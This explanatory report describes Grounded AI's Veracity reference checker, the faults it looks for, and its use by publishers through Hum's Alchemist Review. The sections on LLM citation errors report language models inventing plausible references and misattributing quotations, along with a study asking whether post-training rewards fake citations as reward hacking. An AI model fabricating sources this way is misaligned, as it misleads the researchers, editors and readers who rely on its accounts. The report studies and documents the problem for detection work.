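# Grounded AI's Veracity and the automated checking of references in scholarly publishing

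## What can be wrong with a reference

Grounded AI, a small company in Stevenage, UK, makes Veracity, a software tool that checks the reference lists of scholarly manuscripts. It offers the tool to publishers, who want to know whether cited works exist, whether they are described correctly, whether they are relevant to the subject and whether they have been retracted. The need for such checks has grown since authors began to write with large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained to produce text, such as those behind ChatGPT. When asked for sources, LLMs sometimes cite works that don't exist. In April 2026, *The Growing Problem of Hallucinated Citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026) reported that the news team of the journal *Nature* had used Veracity in an analysis that put the number of 2025 publications containing such references at more than 110,000.

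### References, DOIs and databases

A reference is the entry at the end of a paper that describes a cited work, and a citation is the mention of that work in the text. References let readers trace a statement back to its evidence, and they credit the people who did the earlier work. Citation indexes also count references, and measures such as a researcher's h-index or a journal's impact factor are calculated from those counts. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) note in *GHOSTCITE* that readers assume a cited work exists and supports the claim, and rarely verify either. In their survey of researchers, 76.7% of reviewers did not thoroughly check references.

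A work's metadata are the details that identify it: authors, title, journal, year, volume, pages and often a DOI (digital object identifier). A DOI is a permanent code that a publisher registers for a publication through an agency such as Crossref or DataCite. A slash separates its two parts, as in 10.1000/182, the example in the DOI Foundation's *The Identifier*. The organisation that registers the code has its own prefix and chooses the suffix, as Dublin Core's *Digital Object Identifier* explains. A reader who enters the code at the foundation's website should reach the publication's page. If the page moves, the publisher has to update the link behind the code. One rule in the DOI Foundation's *Numbering*, from an older edition of its handbook, is directly relevant to false references. It states that nobody should infer anything from the characters of a DOI, because only the registered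 metadata show what it identifies.

A person or program tests a reference by looking for a matching record in a bibliographic database, a searchable collection of publication metadata. Crossref holds the metadata that publishers deposit when they register DOIs, so it may lack works without a Crossref DOI. PubMed covers biomedicine and DBLP covers computer science. OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar cover many fields, and Semantic Scholar alone indexes more than 200 million papers, according to *Hallucination Detector* (2026). None of these databases is complete. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) looked up 250 papers from ten medical journals in PubMed and matched only 148. DBLP returned 216 of 247 papers on artificial intelligence but only 22 of 250 on quantum computing, since physicists mostly publish that work in journals outside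 DBLP's scope.

Databases also differ in how much of a work they search. Web of Science, which requires a subscription, searches titles, abstracts and keywords, while Google Scholar searches the full text. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) found 11 results for the phrase "Spanish plume", a weather pattern, in Web of Science and 183 in Google Scholar.

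A Google Scholar entry does not prove that a work is real. When papers cite something Google Scholar cannot locate, it may build a stub record, labelled "CITATION", from the reference itself. The librarian Aaron Tay, in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, examined one such stub, which had collected 43 citations for a paper that does not exist. OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar appear not to create such stubs. Real works can also be missing from a database, so the lack of a record does not prove that a work is false.

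### Kinds of fault

A checker may look for any of eight faults, and the evidence that exposes them differs a good deal.

| Fault | Does the cited work exist? | What exposes the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent work | No | Title searches fail, and the journal's own contents page for that volume lists no such article |
| Frankenstein reference | Its parts do; the work as described does not | A comparison of all the details with a single record |
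| Real DOI on the wrong work | Sometimes | The DOI leads to a different title |
| Real work with a dead DOI | Yes | The DOI fails but a title search succeeds |
| Wrong authors or journal | Yes | A comparison with the publisher's record |
| Retracted work | Yes | A retraction notice |
| Irrelevant work | Yes | A comparison of the work's subject with the citing passage |
| Work that does not support the claim | Yes | A reading of the work against the sentence that cites it |

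*The fake citation landscape*, by Grounded AI co-founder Nick Morley, gives examples that Veracity identified in published papers. One paper cites "Momentum-space topology in materials", by T. Holder and others, in *Nature Communications*. No such article exists, though a Tobias Holder has published there on related topics. A reference to a study of thyroid nodules has a working DOI that leads to a completely different article, and Morley could find no trace of the study. A reference to a real dental trial has a DOI that leads nowhere. This can happen innocently, when somebody mistypes a character, a program misreads a PDF, or a publisher replaces an old DOI with a new one.

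Grounded AI's term "Frankenstein" covers more than one kind of faulty reference. Joe Shockman, the company's chief executive, told Naddaf and Quill that such a reference "is not actually a reference to a real thing". But Morley also applies the label to a later paper's reference to a real 2017 article in *Diabetes*, on human fat cells. The reference named Gofflot, Chartoire and Vasseur, who had published together in *Cell* in 2007 but did not write the *Diabetes* article. An editor can repair that reference by restoring the correct names, but cannot do so when the cited work does not exist. The *Diabetes* entry is a corrupted reference, meaning that it points to a real publication but some of its metadata is wrong. A reference to a work that does not appear to exist is invalid, or "fabricated" in the wording of many studies.

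Any count of false references depends on where one draws this line. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of the computing education literature, counts a reference as hallucinated only if repeated manual searches find no valid record and the entry contains verifiably false information. A missing author or venue is not enough.

A reference's metadata can be entirely correct even if it has one of the last three faults in the table. A retracted work is one that its journal or publisher has withdrawn, and a reference to it may have been sound when the author wrote it. In a later article for the library of Singapore Management University, Tay describes a machine-learning book that Springer Nature retracted after it could not verify 25 of the book's 46 references. Anyone who had already cited the book then had a retracted work in their reference list.

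Irrelevant works have become more of a concern with AI agents that write whole surveys. *BizSage* (2026), which presents one such agent, reports that a rival system, InternAgent-1.5, produced only five invalid references, but that about 40% of its valid ones came from unrelated fields. A checker that tests only whether a work exists would have passed all of these unrelated references.

Checking whether a work supports the claim is harder still, because a person or a program has to read it. Al Kalbani and colleagues found a case in which NotebookLM, Google's tool for answering questions from uploaded documents, attributed a quotation to a published article when the sentence came, word for word, from a referee's comment on the manuscript. They also cite Wu and colleagues, who found that about 30% of individual statements from GPT-4o with web search were not supported by the sources it gave.

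### How an LLM produces a false reference

An LLM without a search tool writes a reference piece by piece instead of looking it up, and each piece is a likely continuation of the text so far. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out that large models rarely misspell words or mismatch parentheses but still make factual errors, and attributes the difference to patterns in the training data. References follow a rigid format, so a model gets the format right. A field's leading authors and journals often appear beside its topics, so those come out plausible too. But the page range of one article may appear only a few times, and no rule would let a model work it out. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues show mathematically that training on next-word prediction makes errors unavoidable for such facts, which lack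 repeated support in the data.

Naddaf and Quill annotate, part by part, a false reference that an AI system produced during a 2025 study. The reference combines real names with plausible details. Its title is "Single-session interventions for mental health: Current status and future directions". The first author is J. L. Schleider, who has published research on single-session interventions for teenage mental health. The other two, M. R. Abel and J. R. Weisz, have both published with Schleider. Some words of the title also appear in the titles of their real papers. The journal, the *Annual Review of Clinical Psychology*, is real. The volume number, 18, fits the stated year of 2022, and the page range, 351–378, is plausible for that volume.

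The DOI, 10.1146/annurev-clinpsy-081219-102012, begins like those of other papers in the journal but leads to no publication. Because the journal's articles share that opening, it is the easiest part for a model to reproduce and is no evidence that the paper exists. A psychologist who knows the field would probably find the whole entry more convincing than an outsider would, since the names and the topic do belong together.

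A model could also decline to answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that training and testing discourage this, since guessing when unsure improves a model's test scores. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, used 900 questions on law, medicine and science to compare versions of models from before and after post-training, the stage at which developers adapt a raw model to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. Asking for citations sharply raised the rate of invalid ones in the post-trained versions but not in the raw ones, and the two effects differed by 47.8 percentage points. Training may have rewarded answers that look well sourced, whether or not the sources exist. The post-trained versions may also have simply followed the instruction to cite, and Naboulsi does not claim to have separated the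 two explanations.

### How often models get references wrong

*Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* (Linardon, Jarman and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment that *Nature*'s reporters cite. In June 2025, the researchers asked GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May 2024, for six literature reviews of about 2,000 words with at least 20 references each. GPT-4o wrote two reviews each on major depressive disorder, binge eating disorder and body dysmorphic disorder, one a general overview and the other a specialised review of digital treatments.

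The team searched for all 176 resulting references in Google Scholar, then looked for the missing ones in other databases and finally in the journals' own issues. Thirty-five (19.9%) were invalid. Of the 141 real references, 64 (45.4%) contained errors, most often a wrong or dead DOI. In total, 99 of the 176 references (56%) were faulty, somewhat below the "nearly two-thirds" in the paper's abstract.

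Invalid references were more common on less familiar subjects. They made up 6% of the references on depression, 28% of those on binge eating disorder and 29% of those on body dysmorphic disorder. GPT-4o had attached DOIs to 33 of the invalid references, and 21 of those DOIs worked but led to unrelated articles, so a check that tested only whether a DOI resolves would have passed those 21. The experiment is small, with one model, one field and one run per prompt, so its percentages are not a reliable guide to other settings.

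Models newer than GPT-4o still produce faulty references. In April and July 2026, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues tested 26 models for *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026). They gave the models biomedical passages with one reference removed and asked for the missing entry, without web search. GPT-4o named a real paper with a working identifier in 47.1% of its responses, and the newer GPT-5.5 did so in 75.8%. But GPT-5.5 got every checked detail right in only 48.1%. Among the five tested models released in 2026, 35.3% of responses were invalid.

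That last figure is higher than the one for GPT-4o in 2025, but the two tests are not comparable. Of the 69 passages, 50 had an invalid reference in print, and some of those may have no obvious real work to cite. Results also vary widely between models. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest share of invalid responses, 10.2%, partly because it declined to answer about half the time. The small model Ministral 3B had the highest, 98.4%. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), an audit of ten models, found a range from 11.4% to 56.8%.

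When a model cited a real paper with a working identifier, it gave the right journal in 97.1% of cases and the right year in 95.8%, but the right author list in only 51.7%. In the incorrect lists, the first author was typically correct and the model had invented the rest.

### Why web search does not remove the errors

Many chatbots now search the web before they answer, but they can still get references wrong. Rao and Callison-Burch tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash by giving each model the title and first author of 931 real papers and asking for a complete reference in BibTeX, a common file format for bibliographies. The models searched in 97.4% of cases, but only 50.9% of the entries were correct in every field. Many of the wrong fields were missing, and 1.8% of all fields were invented.

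The models got 92.7% of fields right for highly cited older papers, but only 65.0% for papers from 2025 and 2026. The accuracy of page numbers fell from 93.2% to 41.4%. The gap should have been small if the models had copied what their searches found, so they seem to still fill in much of an entry from memory. When the researchers had the models revise their entries against records that a separate program fetched, the share of fully correct entries rose to 78.3%.

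Searching the web can also mislead, because false references are already there. When Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT about the non-existent paper with 43 citations, it said the paper was real and pointed to a page from another journal, which had only cited it. Web addresses can be wrong too. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) found that 3% to 13% of the links from ten search-equipped systems neither worked nor had a copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. Most of these probably never existed, though the archive has gaps.

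Specialised search tools avoid inventing works by using ordinary code to write the references. The model marks a statement with the label of a record it has retrieved, and the code inserts that record's stored details. Tay checked 100 references from two such tools, Consensus and Undermind, and found no invented works. The only errors were in the metadata, and many of them seem to have come from the tools' databases.

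General-purpose tools have been catching up. In the searches that Al Kalbani and colleagues scored in the summer of 2026, with models including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, every article named was real, but two of the search reports gave real articles the wrong titles. The researchers excluded a NotebookLM search from the scoring because it had used their benchmark data. That search reported an article that does not exist and gave it the DOI of an unrelated paper.

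### Errors before LLMs

People made these mistakes long before AI. Early citation studies, which Xu and colleagues review, found wrong names, years and page numbers, and sometimes sources that did not exist. In 2003 Simkin and Roychowdhury estimated that only about 20% of citing authors had read the original paper; the rest had probably copied the reference, with any mistakes, from somebody else's list. The blog post *on citations ai and not reading* (2025) treats citing without reading as the core problem and AI as a recent complication. Tay's non-existent paper also seems to predate the chatbots. Some of the works citing it are dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, although they come from poor-quality outlets and the dates may be wrong.

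An error in a reference therefore does not prove that its author used AI. A correct first author followed by invented co-authors is more suspicious than a wrong year or a dead DOI, which could come from anyone, because it is hard to explain as a typing error. In early 2026 the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac learned that a paper in a dental journal had cited a work of his that he did not recognise. The title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021, but the reference gave the journal as *Nature*, and the DOI did not lead to the preprint. Cabanac immediately suspected AI, and one of the dental paper's authors confirmed to Naddaf and Quill that an LLM had suggested the reference.

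## How Veracity checks a reference list

Grounded AI registered as a company in the UK on 10 June 2022, several months before ChatGPT appeared. CorpSignals' *Grounded Ai Limited*, a page of company-register data, lists its company number as 14164566 and its address as a business park in Stevenage. According to Northern Data Group's *Meet the startups*, its founders are Nick Morley, chief executive Joe Shockman and chief technology officer Konrad Rzezniczak. Shockman works from Ashland, Oregon. Morley is head of product and also uses the title "Chief Citation Checker".

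The business is very small, with one employee and current assets of £19,480 according to CorpSignals, which rounds its figures and warns that they may be inaccurate. A publisher that relies on Veracity should probably ask what would happen to its checks and uploaded manuscripts if the company closed or changed hands.

The founders first planned a broader product. Northern Data Group, a computing company that took Grounded AI into its start-up programme, describes a prototype that would sit between AI systems and their users and check facts. Grounded AI planned to start with science and law, where citations matter most, and to offer this "Veracity Engine" more widely later. In May 2025, *eWorkflow partners with Grounded AI to integrate Veracity* (2025), a notice from the publishers' association ALPSP, still described the product as fact-checking and citation technology. By March 2026, SciFlow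 (2026), which makes writing software for academics, was calling it citation checking technology.

Grounded AI may still be interested in the legal market. In December 2025 it applied for a UK trade mark on its name, and the application, published in the Intellectual Property Office's *Trade Mark Journal No.2026/008* (2026), covers legal research as well as citation checking. Applicants often list services they don't offer, so this is weak evidence of a legal product.

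Checking references is a narrower and easier task than checking facts. It mostly requires deciding whether an entry in a list and a record in a database describe the same work, rather than whether a statement is true, which can depend on evidence that experts disagree about.

### From reference list to flag

No public document describes the whole process. Naddaf and Quill outline how the tool searched and graded references for the *Nature* analysis. Hum, a company whose product Alchemist Review screens manuscripts for journals, provides more detail. Alchemist Review launched with Grounded AI's reference checks built in. The two accounts are enough to reconstruct the main steps, but not the software behind them.

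The software first has to find the reference list and split each entry into its parts. This is difficult because reference styles differ. One of the false references that Morley published ends with "Nat. Commun. 12, 2389 (2021)", which a program has to recognise as an abbreviated journal name, a volume, an article number and a year. Another has "Cancer Cytopathol. 2020;128(12):848–856", with the year before the volume and an issue number in brackets. If the program splits an entry in the wrong place, it will search for a title that doesn't exist, and a genuine reference may look invented.

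This seems to have happened in the *Nature* analysis. Naddaf and Quill list unusual formatting among the problems that led to Veracity's false alarms, which are flags on sound references. A flag is a checker's warning that a reference may have a fault, before a person has confirmed it. The file itself can also cause problems. Hum says in its *Alchemist Review FAQ* that its product can handle "noisy" PDFs, such as those with proof versions or attachments, but warns that missing or altered content can affect the results.

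Veracity then searches scholarly databases and the web for an exact match or, failing that, the closest one. The looser search is useful because authors make small mistakes. If a title has one misspelt word, an exact search could return nothing, while a looser one would find the work and let the software report the misspelling.

Searching the web lets Veracity check reports, books and other works that the databases lack, but the evidence it finds there is less reliable. The web already contains false references, and a page that cites a work can look much like a page that hosts it. ChatGPT confused the two when it told Tay that a non-existent paper was real. Grounded AI has not explained how Veracity distinguishes them.

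Next, the software compares the reference with the record it found. In the *Nature* analysis, the major issues included mismatched titles or DOIs, missing authors and incorrect journals. Naddaf and Quill do not specify the minor ones. SciFlow, which does not rank the issues by severity, says Veracity also looks for inconsistent publication years.

A mismatch can also come from an error in the database record. Kathryn Weber-Boer of Digital Science, a London company that works with research data, told Naddaf and Quill that the metadata in large databases may not match what appears on publishers' websites. A reference copied correctly from the publisher's website could then be flagged. Weber-Boer also said that a reference without a DOI is harder for an automated tool to identify, since the tool has to rely on the title, names and numbers.

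The last step is to grade the results of the comparison. Grounded AI marked a reference as especially problematic if the tool could not find a cited work that should have been easy to find, for example because scholarly databases index the journal. This reasoning is sound, because a failed search is informative only if the search would normally succeed.

The share of unmatched references that are invented depends heavily on how complete the databases are. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 references are invented and the other 980 are real. If the databases hold 99% of the real works, a search will fail for about 10 real references and all 20 invented ones, so two thirds of the unmatched references are invented. Rao and Callison-Burch looked up 250 real medical papers in PubMed and matched only 148. At that rate, the search would fail for about 400 of the real references, and fewer than one in 20 of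 the unmatched references would be invented.

The same flag therefore deserves much more weight for an article in a leading English-language journal than for one in a small regional journal. Morley advises people who check by hand to be wary of translations and of journals that are hard to access. Grounded AI has not published its criteria for deciding which works should be easy to find.

For the *Nature* analysis, the company also combined the flags into a risk score for each paper, using 20,000 synthetic papers to learn which errors AI typically makes. In everyday use, an editor still has to judge the individual flags. In Knowledgespeak's *Beilstein partners with GroundedAI to strengthen citation verification*, Wendy Patterson, scientific director of the Beilstein-Institut, which publishes journals, called Veracity a "semi-automated" layer of quality control.

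### Four faulty references

Morley used Veracity to find faulty references in peer-reviewed papers. For four of these references, checking the DOI alone would give the wrong answer or none, so a checker needs to make several comparisons. Morley chose them to illustrate the problem and promote the tool, so they can't be used to estimate how many faults Veracity misses.

**Holder.** The reference to "Momentum-space topology in materials" has no DOI, so it can't be checked by DOI. A rule that rejected every reference without a DOI would catch it, but would also reject many real books and older articles. A title search reveals the problem because it finds no close match. The contents of *Nature Communications* for the stated volume confirm that the article isn't there.

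A search for the closest match may well return one of the real papers that Tobias Holder has published in *Nature Communications*. If the software gave too much weight to the author and journal, it might accept the wrong paper and pass the reference, whereas giving more weight to the title would lead it to reject the match. Databases cover the journal well, so the missing article should fall into the group that Grounded AI treats as especially problematic.

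The Zhang reference describes a 2020 article in *Cancer Cytopathology* on needle sampling of suspicious thyroid nodules. Its DOI, 10.1002/cncy.22335, works, so a test that checked only whether the DOI leads somewhere would pass the reference. Most of the DOIs that GPT-4o attached to invalid references in Linardon's experiment would also have passed.

The software can detect the fault by comparing the title in the reference with the title of the article the DOI leads to. If they don't match, the thyroid study could still exist, because an author could have pasted the wrong DOI into a reference to a real paper. A second search, by title, is needed to distinguish a wrong DOI from a nonexistent study. Morley found no sign of the study.

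**Miranda.** This reference is to a real trial, published in *Clinical Oral Investigations* in 2022, of a light treatment for the sensitivity that follows tooth bleaching. The DOI given is invalid, so a checker that relied on it would make the opposite error and report a real paper as missing. A title search finds the trial, and the author only has to replace the DOI.

Morley concludes that a valid DOI is "necessary" but "not sufficient". That is true when a reference includes a DOI and has to be correct in every detail, but the cited work can exist even if the DOI is dead, as the Miranda case itself shows. An editor who treats a dead DOI as proof that a reference was invented would wrongly accuse these authors.

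The reference to the *Diabetes* article on human fat cells would pass both a DOI test and a title search, because the article is real and Morley reports no error except in the author names. Only comparing the names reveals this. The publisher's page lists Anne-Claire Guénantin, Nolwenn Briand, Émilie Capel and others, while the reference begins with Gofflot.

Here the first author's name alone shows the mismatch. But Topaz and colleagues found that when models get an author list wrong, the first author is typically right and the rest are invented. A checker that compared only first authors would catch the Gofflot reference but miss most of these errors. Many citation styles also shorten long lists to "et al.", which leaves fewer names to compare. Grounded AI counts missing authors as a major issue, but has not said whether Veracity compares every name.

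Morley gives a similar example in which the reference places a paper by Kramer and Boelk, on family conflict in hospice care, in a social work journal, but it appeared in the *Journal of Pain and Symptom Management*. A checker that stopped once it found the title would pass this reference too. Morley warns that such errors can prevent databases like Web of Science and Scopus from linking a citation to the right work, so the real authors and journal lose credit for it.

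### The checks that Hum documents

Hum's help pages list the checks in more detail than Naddaf and Quill do. Hum announced Alchemist Review as a joint development with Grounded AI, in which Hum's software analyses the manuscript's content and Grounded AI evaluates the citations. The product is a dashboard that shows editors and research-integrity staff the results for each reference, summaries of the manuscript, and an assessment of how well it fits the journal.

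In the earlier of two versions of its FAQ, Hum writes that Grounded AI runs six background checks but lists only five. The missing check may be DOI validity, which appears in Hum's *Alchemist Review*, a glossary of the dashboard's terms. Hum changed the list in the later version.

| Check | What it tests | Earlier FAQ | Later FAQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source validity | Whether outside sources confirm the cited work | Listed | Listed, with metadata added |
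| Relevance | Whether the work's topic fits the manuscript | Listed | Not listed |
| Editorial notices | Whether the work has a formal retraction | Listed | Listed |
| Self-citation | Whether the manuscript's own authors wrote the work | Listed | Not listed |
| In-text consistency | Whether the text actually cites the reference | Listed | Not listed |
| DOI validity | Whether the DOI has the right format and matches | Not listed | Listed |

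The later version of Hum's *Alchemist Review FAQ* also no longer names Grounded AI or mentions that a member of its team joined the regular interviews with users. Hum gives no reason for these changes. It may have switched to another supplier or its own software, or it may only have rewritten the page. The dropped checks may still run in some form, because the same FAQ explains flags for questionable relevance, self-citation and missing in-text citations. A publisher that specifically wants Veracity should ask Hum who now runs the checks.

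Source validity covers the search and comparison that Morley's examples illustrate. The check on editorial notices is narrower than its name suggests. In response to an FAQ question about whether the product detects retractions and other types of corrections, Hum says only that it detects formal retractions. An editor therefore can't rely on it to show that a journal has corrected a cited paper or published an expression of concern, which warns readers of doubts about the paper.

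Self-citation is often legitimate, since researchers build on their own earlier work. Alchemist Review compares each manuscript with published papers that have a similar number of references, and flags it if it has a higher level of self-citation than most of them. If two of the manuscript's authors wrote the same cited paper, the filtered results show it only once. Hum does not give the cut-off or describe the set of comparison papers. The flag does not show whether the references are real.

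The check on in-text consistency looks for entries in the reference list that the manuscript never cites. Such an entry may be left over from an earlier draft, or somebody may have added it to pad the list. The check needs no outside database, but it does need the full text of the manuscript, so a reference list from Crossref would not be enough.

Relevance is much harder to judge. Hum says this check assesses "topical alignment", meaning whether the cited work and the manuscript deal with related subjects. It could catch a marketing article cited in a manuscript about kidney disease, but a paper on the right subject can still contradict the sentence that cites it.

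SciFlow describes a more ambitious check, in which Veracity looks for signs that a citation may not clearly support the surrounding claim. To judge that well, the software would need the relevant part of the cited work, but many journal articles are behind a paywall. SciFlow does not explain whether Veracity reads the whole article, only the abstract, or neither. Until someone publishes a test of this check, editors should treat a flag as a reason to read the source, and should not assume that a source supports the claim because Veracity didn't flag it.

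### Red, yellow and grey

Alchemist Review sorts its flags into three levels of severity. Red, or critical, flags mark issues that require an editor's attention, and Hum gives a missing DOI, an invalid reference and a known retraction as examples. Yellow flags mark potential issues, such as questionable relevance or a source of doubtful reliability. Grey flags are for information only and cover self-citations and missing in-text citations. The dashboard's opening list shows how many flags of each colour every manuscript has, so editors can see where to look first.

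These totals are easy to misread because a missing DOI and an invented article both count as red. An invented article rarely has an innocent explanation, but a missing DOI often does. A history manuscript that cites 30 old books without DOIs could collect more red flags than a medical manuscript with three invented trials, unless the software makes an exception for works that never had a DOI. Hum mentions no such exception. An editor who ranked manuscripts by the number of red flags might then check the history manuscript before the medical one.

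Hum's documentation is also slightly inconsistent. The glossary describes the colours as the FAQ does, but elsewhere gives the filter settings as "Critical, Minor, or Pass". Hum does not specify a colour for a reference like Gofflot's, which points to a real work but names the wrong authors. The colours also do not correspond to the major and minor issues in the *Nature* analysis, which graded mismatches in metadata and did not rank them against retractions or self-citation.

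The later FAQ adds a Reference Summary, which considers the flagged references together with the manuscript's context and the total number of references. Its overall assessment can differ from the severity of any single flag. Taking the total into account should help, since three faults in a list of 10 are more worrying than three in a list of 200. Hum also says that a reference it cannot verify is not necessarily fabricated, and that an "Integrity Risk" assessment is not a finding of misconduct.

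### Faulty references and AI-written text

Veracity detects faulty references. Neither it nor Alchemist Review detects text written by AI. Hum says it does not try to because available detectors are unreliable and prone to false positives. Instead, Hum flags hallucinated references, which it calls a strong indicator of AI misuse.

An invented article with plausible authors does point towards an LLM, but Hum's wording is too strong for reference faults in general, many of which also have innocent human causes. Flags reflect the state of the reference list and can't show who wrote the paper, and a lack of flags is no evidence about AI either. An author could have an LLM write an entire paper, add references exported from a database, and pass every check on whether the works exist. Another author could write the paper unaided and still get several red flags after letting a chatbot tidy the reference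 list.

### What Grounded AI has not disclosed

Grounded AI has not published the rules by which Veracity decides that a reference and a record match. Every such tool needs a threshold for how similar two titles must be. A strict threshold would flag real works because of a missing subtitle, a translated title or a misspelt word, while a loose one would match an invented reference to a real paper with a similar title, which is the risk in the Holder case. Because the threshold is unpublished, outsiders can't predict which kind of error to expect or tell whether the company has changed the threshold between versions.

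The company has not named the AI models in Veracity either, or said which steps use them. Hum names Google's Gemini 3 Flash as the model behind its chat assistant, but does not name any model behind the reference checks. It matters to users which steps use an LLM. Ordinary code that compares two page numbers gives the same answer each time. An LLM used to judge whether two titles mean the same thing may cope better with translations and odd formats, but it can make mistakes, and its answers may change when the supplier updates the model. Publishers of confidential manuscripts also have reason to ask whether the text goes to an outside AI company.

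The most serious gap is that Grounded AI has not published Veracity's precision, the share of flagged references that are truly faulty, or its recall, the share of faulty references that it flags. Low precision wastes editors' time and may lead them to accuse honest authors, while low recall lets faulty references through. Grounded AI's team acknowledged to Naddaf and Quill that some flags will be wrong, and said that it was still improving the tool.

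Hum makes a much bolder claim on its product page, comparing Alchemist Review to an editorial assistant who "never misses a hallucinated reference". Taken literally, that means a recall of 100%. Hum offers no test to support it, and the only performance figure on the page is the average time editors reported saving with the whole product, 20 minutes per manuscript. The claim is also hard to believe for any tool that accepts the closest match it can find, because some invented references will resemble real works.

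Publishers can measure accuracy for themselves. Hum invites prospective customers to send it 50 manuscripts and receive a full summary of the results. A publisher could use such a trial to test the tool on planted references whose status it already knows. Based on Morley's cases, these could include an invented article in a well-known journal, a working DOI on the wrong title, a real paper with a dead DOI, and a real paper with a correct first author but false co-authors. The publisher should also add sound references that are difficult to check, such as old books, reports and articles in languages other than English. It could then estimate recall from the invented references that pass, and the rate of false alarms from the sound ones that are flagged. Planting two references in each of the 50 manuscripts would provide 100 test cases, enough to tell a tool that misses 5% from one that misses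 30%, but not enough to compare two good tools.

Neither Grounded AI nor Hum has published a price, so a journal has to request a quote before it can weigh the cost of the checks against the staff time they would save.

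## Who uses Veracity, and at what stage

Grounded AI's customers check references while an author is writing, when a manuscript arrives at a journal, while an editor assesses it, or shortly before publication. Morley presents the company's tools as suited to every stage of research and publication, but most known users run the checks at submission or soon after. Some users deal with Grounded AI directly. Most of the large publishers get its checks through Hum's Alchemist Review, and their announcements don't always mention Grounded AI.

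Nearly all the information here comes from press releases, which are good evidence that two organisations signed an agreement but weaker evidence of how many manuscripts the software now checks. Companies rarely announce that a pilot ended without a purchase, so some of the pilots described here may have stopped.

### While the author writes

In March 2026 SciFlow announced that it would build Veracity into its writing software during the year. It named two pilot customers, the Max Planck Society and the Helmholtz Association, both among Europe's largest research organisations. The feature has since reached pilot operation, and SciFlow's *Research Integrity, While You Write* invites more institutions to try it, for all their staff or for selected groups. SciFlow doesn't report how many authors use the checks, or whether researchers at the two original institutions have started using them.

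The author runs the check from inside the document, and each finding links to the place that needs correcting. The main argument for checking this early is that errors are easier to fix. An author who added a reference last week can usually find the right DOI in a minute, while the same error found at a journal can lead to a query, a revision and a delay. False alarms also do less harm because nobody has been accused of anything, and if Veracity fails to find a real book, the author may have it on the desk and can ignore the flag.

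A publisher can't rely on this check, though. Authors decide whether to run it, many write in other software, and anyone can add references afterwards. A dishonest author could also run it repeatedly and replace each invented reference it flags until the list passes. The final list would cite real works, which is an improvement, but the author may not have read any of them.

According to SciFlow, Grounded AI needs only the reference list for most checks, including the search for the cited works and for retractions. It needs the manuscript's text only to judge relevance and to match the citations against the list. Before every run, the user chooses whether to send the list alone or the text as well. SciFlow also says that Grounded AI works under a data processing agreement, uses the data only to produce the report and then deletes it. Those terms apply to SciFlow's users, and a publisher with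 its own contract would have to ask for the same ones.

### At submission

eWorkflow has made the broadest commitment to Veracity. It makes a submission system, the software that authors use to send manuscripts to a journal and editors use to handle them. On 5 May 2025, eWorkflow (2025) announced that Veracity would screen every manuscript submitted through its system. It presented this as routine use from the start and did not mention a trial. It did not say how many journals use the system, so the number of manuscripts screened could be a few hundred a year or many thousands.

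Checking references at submission covers every author, including those who would never check their own, and happens before editors and reviewers have spent time on the paper. But the publisher then pays to check many manuscripts that it will reject for other reasons.

IOP Publishing, which belongs to the UK's Institute of Physics, also checks references at submission, and it helped create Alchemist Review. The product grew out of a project that Hum and Grounded AI ran with Purpose-Led Publishing, a group made up of IOP Publishing, AIP Publishing and the American Physical Society. Hum launched it in early 2025, while live pilots were still running at selected journals.

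Accounts of how widely IOP uses the checks differ:

- In December 2025, Hum's *IOP Publishing explores expanded use of Alchemist Review for editorial workflows* (2025) put the planned coverage at the majority of IOP's proprietary journals, meaning those it owns.
- In April 2026, Naddaf and Quill reported in *Nature* that Grounded AI's tool screens all of IOP's proprietary journals.
- In July 2026, Eggleton (2026), in *Citation manipulation is on the rise. Here’s how we’re tackling it*, wrote that IOP had introduced checks for hallucinated references at submission, using Alchemist Review. Eggleton, who heads peer review and research integrity at IOP, gave no number of journals and did not mention Veracity.

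The accounts use different names because Alchemist Review ran Grounded AI's checks at the time. *Nature*'s reporters named the supplier, while Eggleton named the product that IOP's staff use. The accounts also differ in scope. IOP may have added its remaining journals between December and April, or one of the accounts may be imprecise.

Hum's announcement is ambiguous because it first describes IOP as "exploring broader use" of the product, then describes a new agreement that expands coverage. ALPSP ran the same text under a headline with the word "explores", while Hum's blog used the firmer title *IOP Publishing Expands Alchemist Review*. ALPSP's report is Hum's press release, so it isn't independent confirmation. An editor can reasonably conclude that by mid-2026 IOP was routinely checking new submissions to at least most of the journals it owns.

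Hum collects new manuscripts for Alchemist Review every hour and typically has the analysis ready within 24 hours. That is fast enough for most journals, since few editors make a decision on the first day.

It is less certain whether every manuscript is checked. In its *Alchemist Review Overview*, Hum says the product processes every incoming manuscript. But its FAQ refers to a "random sample" and offers to analyse problematic submissions outside it by special arrangement, perhaps once a week. That answer may be left over from the pilots, although Hum still had it online in December 2026. The difference matters to a publisher because checking a sample can show how common false references are in a journal's submissions but will miss most of the manuscripts that contain them.

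### During editorial assessment

The next opportunity comes when an editor decides whether to send the manuscript to reviewers. The software may have run a day earlier, but a person now reads its flags alongside the paper. Interpreting some flags requires knowledge of the field. Eggleton points out that heavy self-citation can be natural in a small research community, and that a reference that looks irrelevant may describe a related method or have a misleading title.

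The Beilstein-Institut plans to use Veracity directly at this stage, rather than through Alchemist Review. Knowledgespeak reports that the institute will build the tool into its editorial processes so that editors can spend less time on manual cross-checking and more on a paper's scientific merit. The report does not give a starting date or specify whether the checks will cover all of Beilstein's publications.

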